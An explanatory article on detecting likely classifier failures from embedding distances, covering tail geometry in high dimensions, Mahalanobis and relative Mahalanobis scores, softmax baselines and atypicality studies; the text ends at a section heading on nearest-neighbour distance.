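# Using the tails and shape of embedding distributions to flag inputs on which a model is likely to fail

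## What is an embedding, and what counts as its tail?

A neural network that classifies photographs, reads scans or writes text will sometimes give a wrong answer with no outward sign of trouble. Some methods for catching these errors use the network's embeddings. An embedding is a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, that the network computes from an input partway through producing its answer. The embeddings of the training data form clouds, and if a new input's embedding lies far outside them, training may have prepared the network badly for that input. Engineers can measure how far out an embedding lies, or how the embeddings of many inputs spread, and use the result to decide whether to withhold an answer, pass it to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

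### From a photograph to a flag

A classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes receives each photograph as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using weights learned in training. The last layer is usually a linear map that produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the ten logits into probabilities that sum to one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole computation as softmax(c(e(x))), where x is the input, e is all the layers up to the last, and c is the last layer. The embedding is e(x), the vector that enters the last layer. Other layers have embeddings too, but this is the usual choice. In SwinV2-B, an image network that *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines closely, the embedding holds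 1,024 numbers.

Flagging an input also requires a reference set, a score and a threshold. The reference set, usually the training data, defines what is normal. The score is a single number that compares the input's embedding with the reference set, such as the embedding's distance from the average training embedding. The threshold is the point beyond which a score counts as too extreme, and researchers often set it so that 95% of normal inputs pass.

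The same method is easier to see in an example without embeddings. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor for a system that finds runways in images taken during landing. They computed four properties of every training image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges), fitted a distribution to each property, and used a quantile such as 1% to set limits beyond which values count as extreme. The monitor flags a new image if any property falls beyond its limits. An embedding monitor does much the same with hundreds of learned properties.

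The choice of reference set can slightly affect how many errors a monitor catches. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that their network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and that it makes little sense to count those as examples of safe inputs. When they removed these images from the reference set of a simple monitor that draws boxes around embeddings, the share of errors it caught rose from 0.75 to 0.77 on average, with almost no loss of precision.

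### Rare, out of distribution, unusual or wrong

These four descriptions of an input often travel together, and much confusion comes from treating one as proof of another.

A rare input is one that the training distribution does produce, but seldom. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a hundred airplanes for every truck. If a network places a truck photo among the other trucks and labels it correctly, the photo is unusual only in being rare. Networks often do worse than this, and in this study the embeddings of the scarce classes overlapped heavily with those of images from outside the training distribution.

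An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data, because it shows a new kind of object or because the conditions have changed. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 test photos by increasing factors. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4, but the network still labelled one example cat "cat" at factor 4. That photo is OOD but not a failure, and its embedding will also look ordinary if the layers cancel out most of the added brightness. The falling accuracies also show that OOD has no natural boundary. At factor 2 the network is right on about four in five of the photos, and the data don't determine whether those photos still belong to the training distribution.

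Whether an embedding is unusual depends on the network as much as on the input. In SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that images with long embedding vectors got high distance scores whether they were OOD or not. A common kind of photograph, correctly labelled, can therefore land in the tail because its vector is long. Inputs that the network gets wrong can also fall outside the tail. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs, which were all OOD and all misclassified. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, and their embeddings overlapped. A standard distance score separated dogs from in-distribution images barely better than chance.

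A failure is a wrong or unusable output. In Guérin and colleagues' brightness experiment, the network labelled an unaltered test photo of a frog "ship". Nothing about the photo is new or rare. If its embedding lies well within the cluster of ship embeddings, no measure of distance from the training data will reveal the error.

Even a perfect OOD detector would miss some of a model's failures. Guérin and colleagues simulated one that rejects every OOD image and accepts every normal one, and counted how many of the network's errors it would stop. Across 18 experiments with new classes, the median share was below 93%. With altered images and adversarial attacks (inputs that someone has modified to cause a mistake), the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices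 for Failure Detection*, make the same complaint about the field, where researchers say they want to catch a classifier's failures but then test whether their scores catch outliers.

Dario and colleagues reserve the name "OOD monitor" for methods that use only the input. They argue that an unusual embedding may come from an unusual input or from the model representing an ordinary input badly, and that a monitor using embeddings cannot distinguish the two. That seems right, and it may even be an advantage for catching failures, since the monitor can flag both cases.

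### A tail in 768 dimensions

The word "tail" has two uses here. In "long-tailed" training data, the tail is the classes with few examples, like the trucks above. The tail of an embedding distribution is the small share of embeddings farthest from the bulk, and "farthest" needs a careful definition.

With one measurement, such as height, most people are near the average and the tails are the two extremes. Suppose, as an idealisation, that an embedding has 768 numbers, a common length, and that each independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Its squared distance from the mean is then the sum of 768 squared values, each with mean 1 and variance 2. The sum therefore has mean 768 and variance 1,536, or a standard deviation of about 39, so almost no embeddings are near the mean. It follows a chi-squared distribution, whose 99th percentile is about 862.

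Taking square roots gives a typical distance of 27.7 from the centre, and 98% of all points lie in a thin shell between 26.1 and 29.4. The chance that a point falls within 19.6 of the centre, about 70% of the typical distance, is below one in 10³⁰. *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal* (Vowels, 2022) quotes figures for 100 dimensions, where the typical distance is 10. About 84% of points lie between 9 and 11, and only 0.2% lie within 8 of the centre.

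Points rarely fall near the centre because there is hardly any volume there, even though the probability density is highest at the centre, as *SCOPED* (2025) notes. Vowels cites a United States Air Force study of 4,063 men, in which none was close to average on all ten body measurements. The effect does not require the coordinates to be independent. *Experiments with Random Projection* (2013) states that, for a normal distribution with any covariance, the squared Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by the spread of the data, concentrates around the number of dimensions.

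The tail should therefore be defined by a score computed from the whole vector, not by single coordinates. In the 768-dimensional example, a rule that flagged any point with a coordinate more than three standard deviations from its mean would flag about 87% of points. Stretching every coordinate of a typical point by 6% would move it to the 99th percentile of distance from the mean without making any one coordinate stand out.

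A point can also be unusual because it lies too close to the centre. Vowels argues that such points should count as outliers, and a threshold that flags only large distances will miss them. Similarly, Müller and Hein found that real networks tend to produce short embeddings for black or single-colour images, which get low Mahalanobis scores and often pass as normal.

Real embeddings also vary more in length than the idealisation predicts. When Müller and Hein simulated embeddings from the normal distributions they had fitted to SwinV2-B, the vector lengths varied little. The actual lengths varied a lot and had heavy tails, meaning more extreme values than a normal distribution with the same variance would give. The figure of 862 is therefore useful for intuition but bad as a threshold, and a percentile taken from the scores of real, ordinary inputs is safer.

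### One input or a whole batch

The score can also be applied to a batch of inputs, and the result may differ from scoring each input alone. In the same idealised example, a single input with a squared distance of 780 is unremarkable. If 100 independent inputs average 780, something has probably changed, because their average has a standard deviation of only 3.9, which puts 780 three standard deviations above the expected 768. But averaging can hide a single outlier. One input at 1,000 among 99 ordinary ones raises the average by just 2.3, too little to make the batch stand out.

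*Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) formalizes this idea. A sequence of N draws is "typical" if its average log-density is close to the value expected for the distribution. This can test a single input (N = 1) or a batch.

Some measures summarize a whole dataset rather than score each input. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) condenses the embeddings of a normal dataset into one number meant to indicate how a network may fail on out-of-distribution data. Someone can use such a number to choose between two networks, but not to flag individual inputs.

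### Measuring a flag on ten inputs

Whether a score works depends on what it is used to find. The ten inputs below are invented, and the distances are on the 768-dimensional scale.

| Input | Squared distance | Origin | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 702 | normal | right |
| B | 725 | normal | right |
| C | 741 | normal | wrong |
| D | 760 | normal | right |
| E | 772 | OOD | wrong |
| F | 790 | normal | right |
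| G | 815 | normal | right |
| H | 870 | OOD | right |
| I | 930 | OOD | wrong |
| J | 1,040 | OOD | wrong |

A threshold of 862 flags H, I and J, which are two of the four failures and one correct answer. It misses the other two failures, C and E.

Researchers mostly use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to judge the score without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the OOD inputs are the positive cases, there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of an OOD and a normal input. The OOD input has the larger distance in 22 of them (E has a smaller distance than F and G), so the AUROC is 0.92. If the failures (C, E, I and J) are the positive cases, they have larger distances than the six correct answers in only 17 of 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. The same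 score is therefore excellent at detecting OOD inputs but mediocre at detecting failures.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as normal when the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. With only six normal inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all six, so the threshold goes just above G. That threshold also accepts E, one of the four OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 25%. A "false positive" here is an OOD input accepted as normal, not a false alarm, which is a normal input flagged as OOD.

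The risk-coverage curve measures only failures. To draw it, we accept the inputs in order, smallest distance first, and compute the error rate among those accepted after each one. The error rate is zero at 20% coverage (A and B), rises to 33% when C is added, is 40% at half coverage, falls to 25% at 80% and ends at 40%, the model's overall error rate. The area under the curve, computed as the average over the ten steps, is about 0.26. A score that put all four failures last would give 0.11, and a random order would give 0.40 on average. Jaeger and colleagues recommend this area as the main measure because it reflects both how often the classifier errs and how well the score separates errors from correct predictions.

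### The baseline to beat

The probability a classifier gives its top class, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is available without extra computation, and a low value flags the input. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested MSP separately on detecting errors and detecting OOD inputs. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUROC of 0.93 for errors and 0.96 for OOD images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 0.87 and 0.90. The probability can be far too high: a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. MSP is still useful because wrong answers tend to get lower values than right ones, even when all the values are too high.

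MSP has proved hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues found no method that beat softmax baselines across a realistic range of failure sources, though some did better on entirely new classes. Li and colleagues still described MSP as highly competitive in 2025. It performs worse when the training classes are very unequal in size. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this imbalance lowered its AUROC for OOD images from 85.9% to 72.3% and raised its FPR95 from 52.5% to 66.1%. *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that imbalanced training data still often lead to high false positive rates.

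Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, call MSP the standard failure predictor and identify a structural blind spot: to a first approximation, MSP does not change when an embedding moves at right angles to the direction in which confidence changes fastest. The linear last layer maps 768 numbers to ten logits, so an embedding can move in at least 758 independent directions without changing any logit. Moving in these directions can take the embedding arbitrarily far from the training data while MSP stays exactly the same.

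## Why would a model fail more often on inputs in the tail?

Training constrains a network's predictions less where there are few examples. Many functions agree with the training labels in the middle of a cluster of embeddings but disagree with one another at its edge. Training selects one of these functions, and the data give little reason to think its predictions at the edge are correct.

### One example, or none

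In the best-known theory of this problem, from *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019), each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Photos labelled "bird", for example, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common, and most are rare. The theory's central assumption is that a learner may be unable to predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from that subpopulation.

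Feldman gives a numerical example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i (a Zipf distribution). The most common subpopulation supplies about 4,400 examples, while the rarest has less than a one-in-ten chance of supplying any. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. By the Good–Turing estimate, this is also roughly the chance that the next input comes from a subpopulation with no training examples. If labels are clean and one example is enough to learn a subpopulation, the best learner makes errors only on these unseen subpopulations. With ten equally common classes, it can only guess on such inputs and is wrong nine times in ten, so its overall error rate is about 15%, which matches the figure Feldman reports for the best possible learner.

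Feldman's main conclusion is that the best strategy for a learner is to memorise the labels of lone examples. A learner memorises a label if it predicts that label after training on the example but probably would not have done so otherwise. If a lone example comes from a subpopulation with a frequency of about one in n, where n is the size of the training set, memorising its label will help with future inputs. The example may instead come from a subpopulation so rare that it will hardly ever return. The learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit of the first. In the Zipf case, failing to fit lone examples adds about 7 percentage points to the learner's error rate. A network's answers across a whole rare subpopulation may therefore depend on one training label, which could be wrong.

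Some evidence fits this account. Training methods that protect privacy limit how much a network can memorise about any one example, and in a comparison Feldman cites, one such method lowered accuracy on photos of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. But the theory relies on strong assumptions, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such results apply to more typical datasets. A rare input may also be easier than its frequency suggests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine what it has memorised from separate rare examples, which would let it handle some combinations that never occurred in training.

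Extending the argument from rare inputs to unusual embeddings takes another step. Feldman assumes "coupling", meaning that a model's prediction on one member of a subpopulation tends to match its predictions on the others. Coupling is plausible for nearest-neighbour rules, and for linear classifiers in many dimensions if the subpopulations are sufficiently uncorrelated. Feldman expects it in deep networks too, because their last hidden layer has some properties of both. But an unseen subpopulation can still lie close to the training data, as the dogs in Li and colleagues' work did. A distance score can catch this kind of failure only if the network embeds the unfamiliar inputs away from the training data.

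### What an average hides

If a subpopulation is rare, a model can fail on nearly all of it without much effect on its overall accuracy. For example, *The Devil is in the Tails* (Zhou, Kim et al., 2023) reports that TreeVul, which predicts the type of vulnerability a software patch fixes, was right on 73.1% of patches overall. Its accuracy was 88.5% on a common type that made up 15.8% of the data, but only 11.1% on incorrect authorization, which made up 1.3%. If the test patches have the same mix, raising accuracy on incorrect authorization to 88.5% would raise overall accuracy by only about one percentage point.

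Six of the 113 vulnerability types in that dataset accounted for almost half of the patches. The other 107 included 14 of the 25 types ranked most dangerous in 2022, so rare types can still be important. Across three programming tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that models did between 30% and 254% worse on infrequent labels. (A gap above 100% is only possible if it is measured relative to the lower score.) Two training methods that give rare classes more weight had improved results on rare image classes by 9% and 29%, but they raised accuracy on code by only 0.3% to 1.4%. Zhou and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to recognise tail inputs so that it could warn users. Its accuracy was 66.7% to 84.4%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

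The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes several reasons language models fail on rare facts. The expected size of the training update from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears, so common material can overwrite what little the model learned about a rare one. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions, and the resulting interference mostly affects infrequent features. Other errors arise after the embedding is computed, because common methods of generating text discard low-probability words, which may include the right word for a rare fact. There is no particular reason to expect a distance score on embeddings to catch this last kind of error.

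### Confidence that keeps growing

The usual last layer does not guarantee that a model becomes less confident in the tail, which makes errors there matter more. Suppose an embedding produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for three classes, which softmax turns into a top probability of 67%. If the last layer has no constant terms, doubling the length of the embedding doubles the logits and raises the top probability to 87%. Tripling the length raises it to 95%. The input could now be far from any training example, but the model's confidence has increased. Moving straight outwards can therefore be worse than moving within Shin and Kim's blind spot, where confidence stays the same.

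Real inputs may not move in this direction. A model usually becomes less confident when an embedding drifts between two clusters, and the single-colour images that Müller and Hein examined tended to have short embeddings rather than long ones. This argument shows that overconfidence in the tail is possible, but how common it is has to be measured.

### Atypicality and its four quadrants

The most thorough measurements come from Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*. They define the atypicality of an input x as

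a(x) = −max_y log P(X = x | Y = y).

Atypicality here is the negative logarithm of an input's probability density under the class that makes the input most probable. A dog photo that resembles many training dogs has low atypicality, while a photo that is improbable under every class has high atypicality.

The true densities are unknown, so the paper estimates them by fitting one normal distribution per class to the training embeddings. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share one covariance matrix, because estimating a separate matrix for each would take far more data. Atypicality then equals half the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, plus a constant, so ranking inputs by atypicality is the same as ranking them by that distance. As a check, the paper also uses the average distance to the five nearest training embeddings, with broadly similar results.

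Combining atypicality with confidence gives four quadrants, which they illustrate with unusual renditions of familiar objects:

- **Reliable:** typical and confident, such as an ordinary golden retriever.
- **Extrapolation:** atypical but confident, such as a toy hog unlike anything in the training data. The confidence may be far too high.
- **Ambiguous:** typical but unconfident, such as an image that could be either a hog or a comic book. Low confidence is appropriate here.
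- **Untrustworthy:** atypical and unconfident, such as an origami hog.

Confidence alone treats the first two alike, and it does the same with the last two. This is the case for measuring atypicality separately.

### Accuracy and calibration, group by group

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ranked test inputs from most typical to most atypical, split them into equal groups, and measured accuracy and expected calibration error in each group. To calculate calibration error, they sorted a group's predictions into ten bins by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If a model is 90% confident on average in one bin but right only 80% of the time, that bin's gap is 10 points.

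The ranking used to form the groups depends on the experiment. For networks trained on balanced data, it uses the embedding density described above. For imbalanced data, it uses the rarity of the class, −log P(Y = y). For the language model, Alpaca-7B, it uses the negative log-likelihood that the model assigns to the prompt. The table lists each series from the most typical group to the most atypical. "LT" marks versions of datasets with very unequal class sizes.

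| Dataset | Ranked by | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet50) | embedding density | plotted only | 2.1, 2.9, 4.1, 4.2, 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | embedding density | plotted only | 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9, 14.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | embedding density | plotted only | 0.7, 2.9, 10.1, 25.7, 37.1 |
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | embedding density | plotted only | 0.5, 1.6, 3.4, 6.1, 6.5 |
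| ImageNet-LT | class rarity | 71.6, 59.2, 48.1, 30.9, 11.3 | 1.9, 3.2, 8.1, 17.1, 32.4 |
| Places365-LT | class rarity | 49.2, 38.7, 31.7, 21.8, 8.1 | 15.9, 20.8, 27.0, 33.4, 43.7 |
| CIFAR-10-LT | class rarity | 92.7, 82.5, 67.2, 77.9, 58.4 | 1.7, 5.4, 15.2, 9.8, 24.4 |
| CIFAR-100-LT | class rarity | 66.0, 52.3, 43.1, 34.4, 26.9 | 13.8, 23.5, 29.5, 38.1, 40.3 |
| AG News (topics) | prompt likelihood | 68.1, 67.1, 65.7, 58.0 | 18.0, 16.5, 16.9, 20.2 |
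| IMDB (film reviews) | prompt likelihood | 88.7, 85.1, 79.5, 75.6 | 2.3, 2.4, 5.1, 6.3 |
| TREC (question types) | prompt likelihood | 74.4, 68.0, 59.2, 54.4 | 13.9, 21.7, 23.8, 20.7 |

Only the balanced rows concern an embedding tail. Yuksekgonul and colleagues plot accuracy falling with atypicality in this setting too, but their tables give only calibration error. If the calibration error in the last group is all overconfidence, accuracy there can't exceed about 86% on CIFAR-10, where the error is 14.2%, or about 63% on CIFAR-100, because confidence can't exceed 100%. On CIFAR-10, calibration error is below 1% in each of the first four groups, so nearly all the miscalibration is in the outermost fifth of the embeddings. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that among predictions with similar confidence, the atypical ones were more overconfident, which suggests that atypicality carries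 some information that confidence lacks.

Accuracy falls most steeply in the imbalanced rows, partly because the training classes were very unequal in size while the test classes were equal. A network trained on unequal classes tends to favour the common ones, which lowers its accuracy on a balanced test. Yuksekgonul and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the log-probabilities according to atypicality and adding a constant for each class. On Places365-LT, this raised accuracy in the rarest fifth of classes from 8.1% to 28.3% and lowered it in the most common fifth from 49.2% to 41.2%. The network had evidently learned more about the rare classes than its original predictions showed.

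CIFAR-10-LT also breaks the pattern, because the fourth group did better than the third. Each group contains only two classes, and some classes are harder for reasons besides rarity, perhaps including how widely their embeddings scatter. The calibration errors for AG News and TREC don't rise steadily either, although accuracy falls at every step on all three language tasks. The prompt likelihood score, as defined, adds up over the whole text, so a long prompt will tend to look atypical whatever it contains.

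In a case study on 16,577 clinical images of skin lesions in nine classes, the same correction seemed to help every skin-tone group without using skin-tone labels. Accuracy with the correction was 69% in the worst group, higher than the 63% that two other methods reached in their best group. But 66% of the images show inflammatory conditions, so always answering "inflammatory" would score about as well overall. The other two methods only rescale confidence and can't change the top answer, so the gain may come more from the constants added for each class than from atypicality.

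A further test used prediction sets, which are lists of classes built to contain the right one a given share of the time, here 95%. On ImageNet, two standard methods met this target overall but missed it for atypical inputs. Setting separate thresholds for groups of inputs with different confidence and atypicality made the sets contain the right class more often where they had done so too rarely.

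### Overconfidence can grow while errors fall

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove a theorem (their Theorem 3.1) that does not explain the falling accuracies, though it is easy to read as if it did. It concerns a simple artificial problem in which each input X is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. The label is 1 with probability σ(⟨β\*, X⟩) and −1 otherwise, where β\* is a fixed vector and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A logistic regression estimates β\* from n labelled examples. Atypicality is ‖X‖²/2, so atypical inputs are long vectors.

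The theorem assumes that β\* is short, that the ratio d/n is fixed and small, and that n is large. Under these conditions, the fitted model is overconfident on average, and when inputs are sorted by length into equal groups, overconfidence increases from each group to the next. The gap is larger when there are fewer training examples.

The proof uses the fact that logistic regression fitted in this way is overconfident by an amount that grows with its confidence, at least while the fitted logit lies between −1 and 1. Longer inputs tend to have larger logits, so the model is more confident on them and hence more overconfident. The proof doesn't account for the finding that real networks are more overconfident on atypical inputs at the same level of confidence. But the artificial problem does imply something similar, because the fitted vector doesn't point exactly along β\*, and the part of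 the true logit that it misses tends to grow with the input's length.

Error rates go the other way. Write an input as a length r times a direction s. A classifier that knows β\* gives the likelier label, and its chance of being wrong is

1 / (1 + e^(r|⟨β\*, s⟩|)).

This error rate falls as r grows in every direction s except those perpendicular to β\*, where it stays at one half. Direction and length are independent for these inputs, so the error rate averaged over directions falls too. The fitted classifier's average error rate also falls if its vector is less than 90 degrees from β\*. Its error rate rises with length in directions where the fitted and true answers disagree, but equally decisive directions where they agree outnumber these.

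For example, take an input with a true logit of 0.5 and a fitted model whose logits are 20% too large. The model's confidence is 64.6% and its accuracy is 62.2%. If the input vector doubles in length, confidence rises to 76.9% and accuracy to 73.1%. The gap between them grows from 2.3 to 3.7 percentage points, while the error rate drops from 38% to 27%. At a true logit of 5, the gap shrinks to 0.4 points, which shows why the theorem requires β\* to be short.

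Long inputs are easier here because they lie farther from the decision boundary and the same logistic rule holds everywhere. This isn't guaranteed for photographs or sentences. The higher error rate in the tail is therefore an empirical finding about particular networks and data, and it needs to be checked for each new model.

### Tests from 2026

In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) trained networks to tell vulnerable C and C++ functions from their patched versions, using equal numbers of each so that guessing would score 50%. They measured how far each test function's embedding lay from its nearest training neighbours and sorted the functions into ten groups by distance. Accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points, towards chance, as distance increased.

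Distance from the training data was less good at predicting which kind of change would reduce accuracy most. Functions from vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024, later than the training data, were farthest away, but accuracy dropped most on functions from software projects absent from training. Models can also fail in dense regions. Among patched functions, the false alarm rate rose from 9.4% in the tenth farthest from vulnerable training examples to 58.8% in the closest tenth.

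*Below-ground Fungal Biodiversity Can be Monitored Using Self-Supervised Learning Satellite Features* (2026) reports a weaker link between unusual embeddings and error in a model that predicts fungal diversity from satellite data. The 10% of samples with the largest errors were on average 0.83 standard deviations farther from the training embeddings. The 10% with the most unusual embeddings accounted for 16.5% of the total error, 1.65 times the share expected from a random 10%. The 10% with the largest errors accounted for 39.7%, so flagging unusual embeddings did better than chance but missed most of the worst cases.

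*Think Before You Link* (2026) covers matching names in several languages to the right entries in a knowledge base. The error rate was 31.1% for rare entities and 8.4% for the rest. An entity counted as rare if it fell in the bottom 5% on any of 15 measures. None of these was an embedding distance, so the result supports a link between rarity and error but does not show that embedding distance can detect either.

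*ShiftGuard* (2026) found that adding a distance score to confidence did not help detect an image classifier's errors. One suggested reason is that a well-trained network makes its confident predictions close to the class centres, so the two scores partly carry the same information. Their rank correlation was about 0.39, and the rest of the distance score may have been mostly noise. *ShiftGuard* used a simple distance to a class centre, with each coordinate scaled separately, and leaves open whether a full Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour distance would do better.

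## How is the distance of an input from the training data measured?

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between an embedding's coordinates, which the simple distance in *ShiftGuard* ignores. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) turned the Mahalanobis distance into a score for neural networks in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and many later scores are variations on theirs.

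### The Mahalanobis score, step by step

1. Compute the embedding φ(x) of every training input, and average the embeddings in each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training embedding the mean of its own class, and compute one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together.
3. For a new input x, compute the squared distance to every class mean, d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).
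4. Keep the smallest of these squared distances as the score.
5. Flag the input if its score exceeds a threshold, usually the value that 95% of normal inputs stay below.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, which within a class are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. If one class has its mean at (0, 0), the points (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both 3 units from that mean in ordinary distance. Dividing each squared difference by its variance gives a scaled squared distance of 3²/9 = 1 for (3, 0), which is one standard deviation away, and 3²/1 = 9 for (0, 3), which is three. If the class follows a normal distribution, 95% of its members have a scaled squared distance below 5.99, so a threshold there would flag (0, 3) but not (3, 0).

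With two more classes of the same shape and size, whose means are at (−12, 0) and (12, 0), the point (9, 0) is at a squared distance of 9 from the middle class but only 1 from the class on the right, so its score is 1 and it passes. This happens even if the model assigns the point to the middle class, because the score doesn't depend on the model's answer.

If the coordinates are correlated, the matrix Σ⁻¹ does the same calculation along rotated axes, the eigenvectors of Σ. The squared distance is the sum of l_j²/λ_j over all axes, where l_j is the displacement along the j-th axis and λ_j is the variance along it. On the training data, each axis contributes an average of 1 to this sum, however little the embeddings vary along it.

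Axes with almost no variance can therefore inflate the score. If the variance along an axis is 10⁻⁸, a displacement of 0.01 adds 10,000 to the score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) guards against this by adding 10⁻⁵ to the variance along every axis, which reduces the contribution in this example to about 10.

Classes often have to share one covariance matrix. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, has roughly a thousand training images per class, while each embedding from ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 numbers. With fewer images than numbers, a covariance matrix estimated from a single class has zero variance along many directions, so it has no inverse. Pooling the classes provides more than a million images to estimate one matrix.

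### Why normal distributions?

Lee and colleagues justify the score by a link between normal distributions and softmax. If class c follows a normal distribution with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, the log-density of an embedding is −d_c(x)/2 plus a constant. Multiplying out the squared distance gives

d_c(x) = φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) − 2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹φ(x) + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c.

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we convert the densities into class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in φ(x), as in an ordinary softmax layer. Normal classes with a shared covariance would therefore produce a softmax classifier. The converse doesn't hold, because a softmax classifier can work well on classes of many other shapes. Lee and colleagues claim only that the embeddings "might" be normal.

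The term that cancels in the softmax depends on how far out the embedding lies, not on which class it resembles. A distance can therefore add this information to a confidence score.

To support their assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This matched the softmax classifier's accuracy on three datasets, which shows that the fitted distributions put the boundaries between classes in about the right places. But it provides little evidence about the tails, which a monitor uses to flag inputs.

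Their best detection results also relied on more than the distance. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photos of house numbers as the OOD images, the distance alone gave an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for MSP. Two additions lowered it to 3.6%. One slightly changes the pixels of each image to move it towards the nearest class before scoring it, and the other combines scores from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. Müller and Hein note that researchers have since moved to using only the embeddings just before the logits.

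### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain score does well on out-of-distribution (OOD) images that look nothing like the training data, but worse on "near-OOD" images, which show new classes in a familiar style. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) traced this to the axes along which all classes look alike. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The CIFAR-10 images stood out along the 120 axes with the largest variance, but scored about the same as CIFAR-100 images along the rest. Those remaining axes still contributed a large part of the total score, which obscured the difference.

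Their remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

RMD_c(x) = d_c(x) − d_0(x).

Here d_0(x) is the squared distance to the mean of all training embeddings, using a covariance matrix computed without regard to class. The score is again the smallest RMD_c over the classes. Apart from a constant and a factor of −2, RMD_c is the log of the ratio of the embedding's likelihood under class c to its likelihood under the training data as a whole.

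In the example with three classes, the class means spread out along the first axis, so the variance of the whole training set is 105 on that axis and still 1 on the second. The point (0, 3) has a plain score of 9 and a background distance of 9, so its relative score is 0. The point (6, 0), halfway between two classes, has a plain score of 4 and a background distance of 0.3, so its relative score is 3.7. The relative score therefore reverses the plain score's ranking and rates (6, 0) as the stranger of the two points.

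This helps if OOD inputs differ from normal ones in the same respects as the classes differ from each other. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, it raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.53 to 0.69 on a benchmark of genomic sequences. It outperformed MSP by much less, between 0.004 and 0.025 across the three benchmarks on which they trained networks from scratch.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network on the task can remove the need for the correction. For requests typed by users, embeddings from the language model BERT gave an AUROC of 0.75 with the plain distance and 0.92 with the relative distance. After fine-tuning, both distances reached 0.98. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning leaves mostly features that help tell the classes apart.

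They also found that the plain score can get worse while the classifier improves. Partway through training on the genomic sequences, the network's test accuracy was 82.2% and the plain score's AUROC was 0.66. By the end, accuracy had risen to 85.7% and the AUROC had fallen to 0.53. The relative score improved along with accuracy.

The relative distance requires only one more mean and one more matrix, but it can miss inputs that are far from every class. In the example, the point (0, 30) is thirty standard deviations from every class and still has a relative score of 0, because the background distance cancels the whole displacement. Something like this may happen in real networks. In Müller and Hein's tests of a ResNet-50, the relative score lowered FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% on two near-OOD datasets, but raised it from 32.2% to 61.2% on three datasets farther from the training data.

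### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

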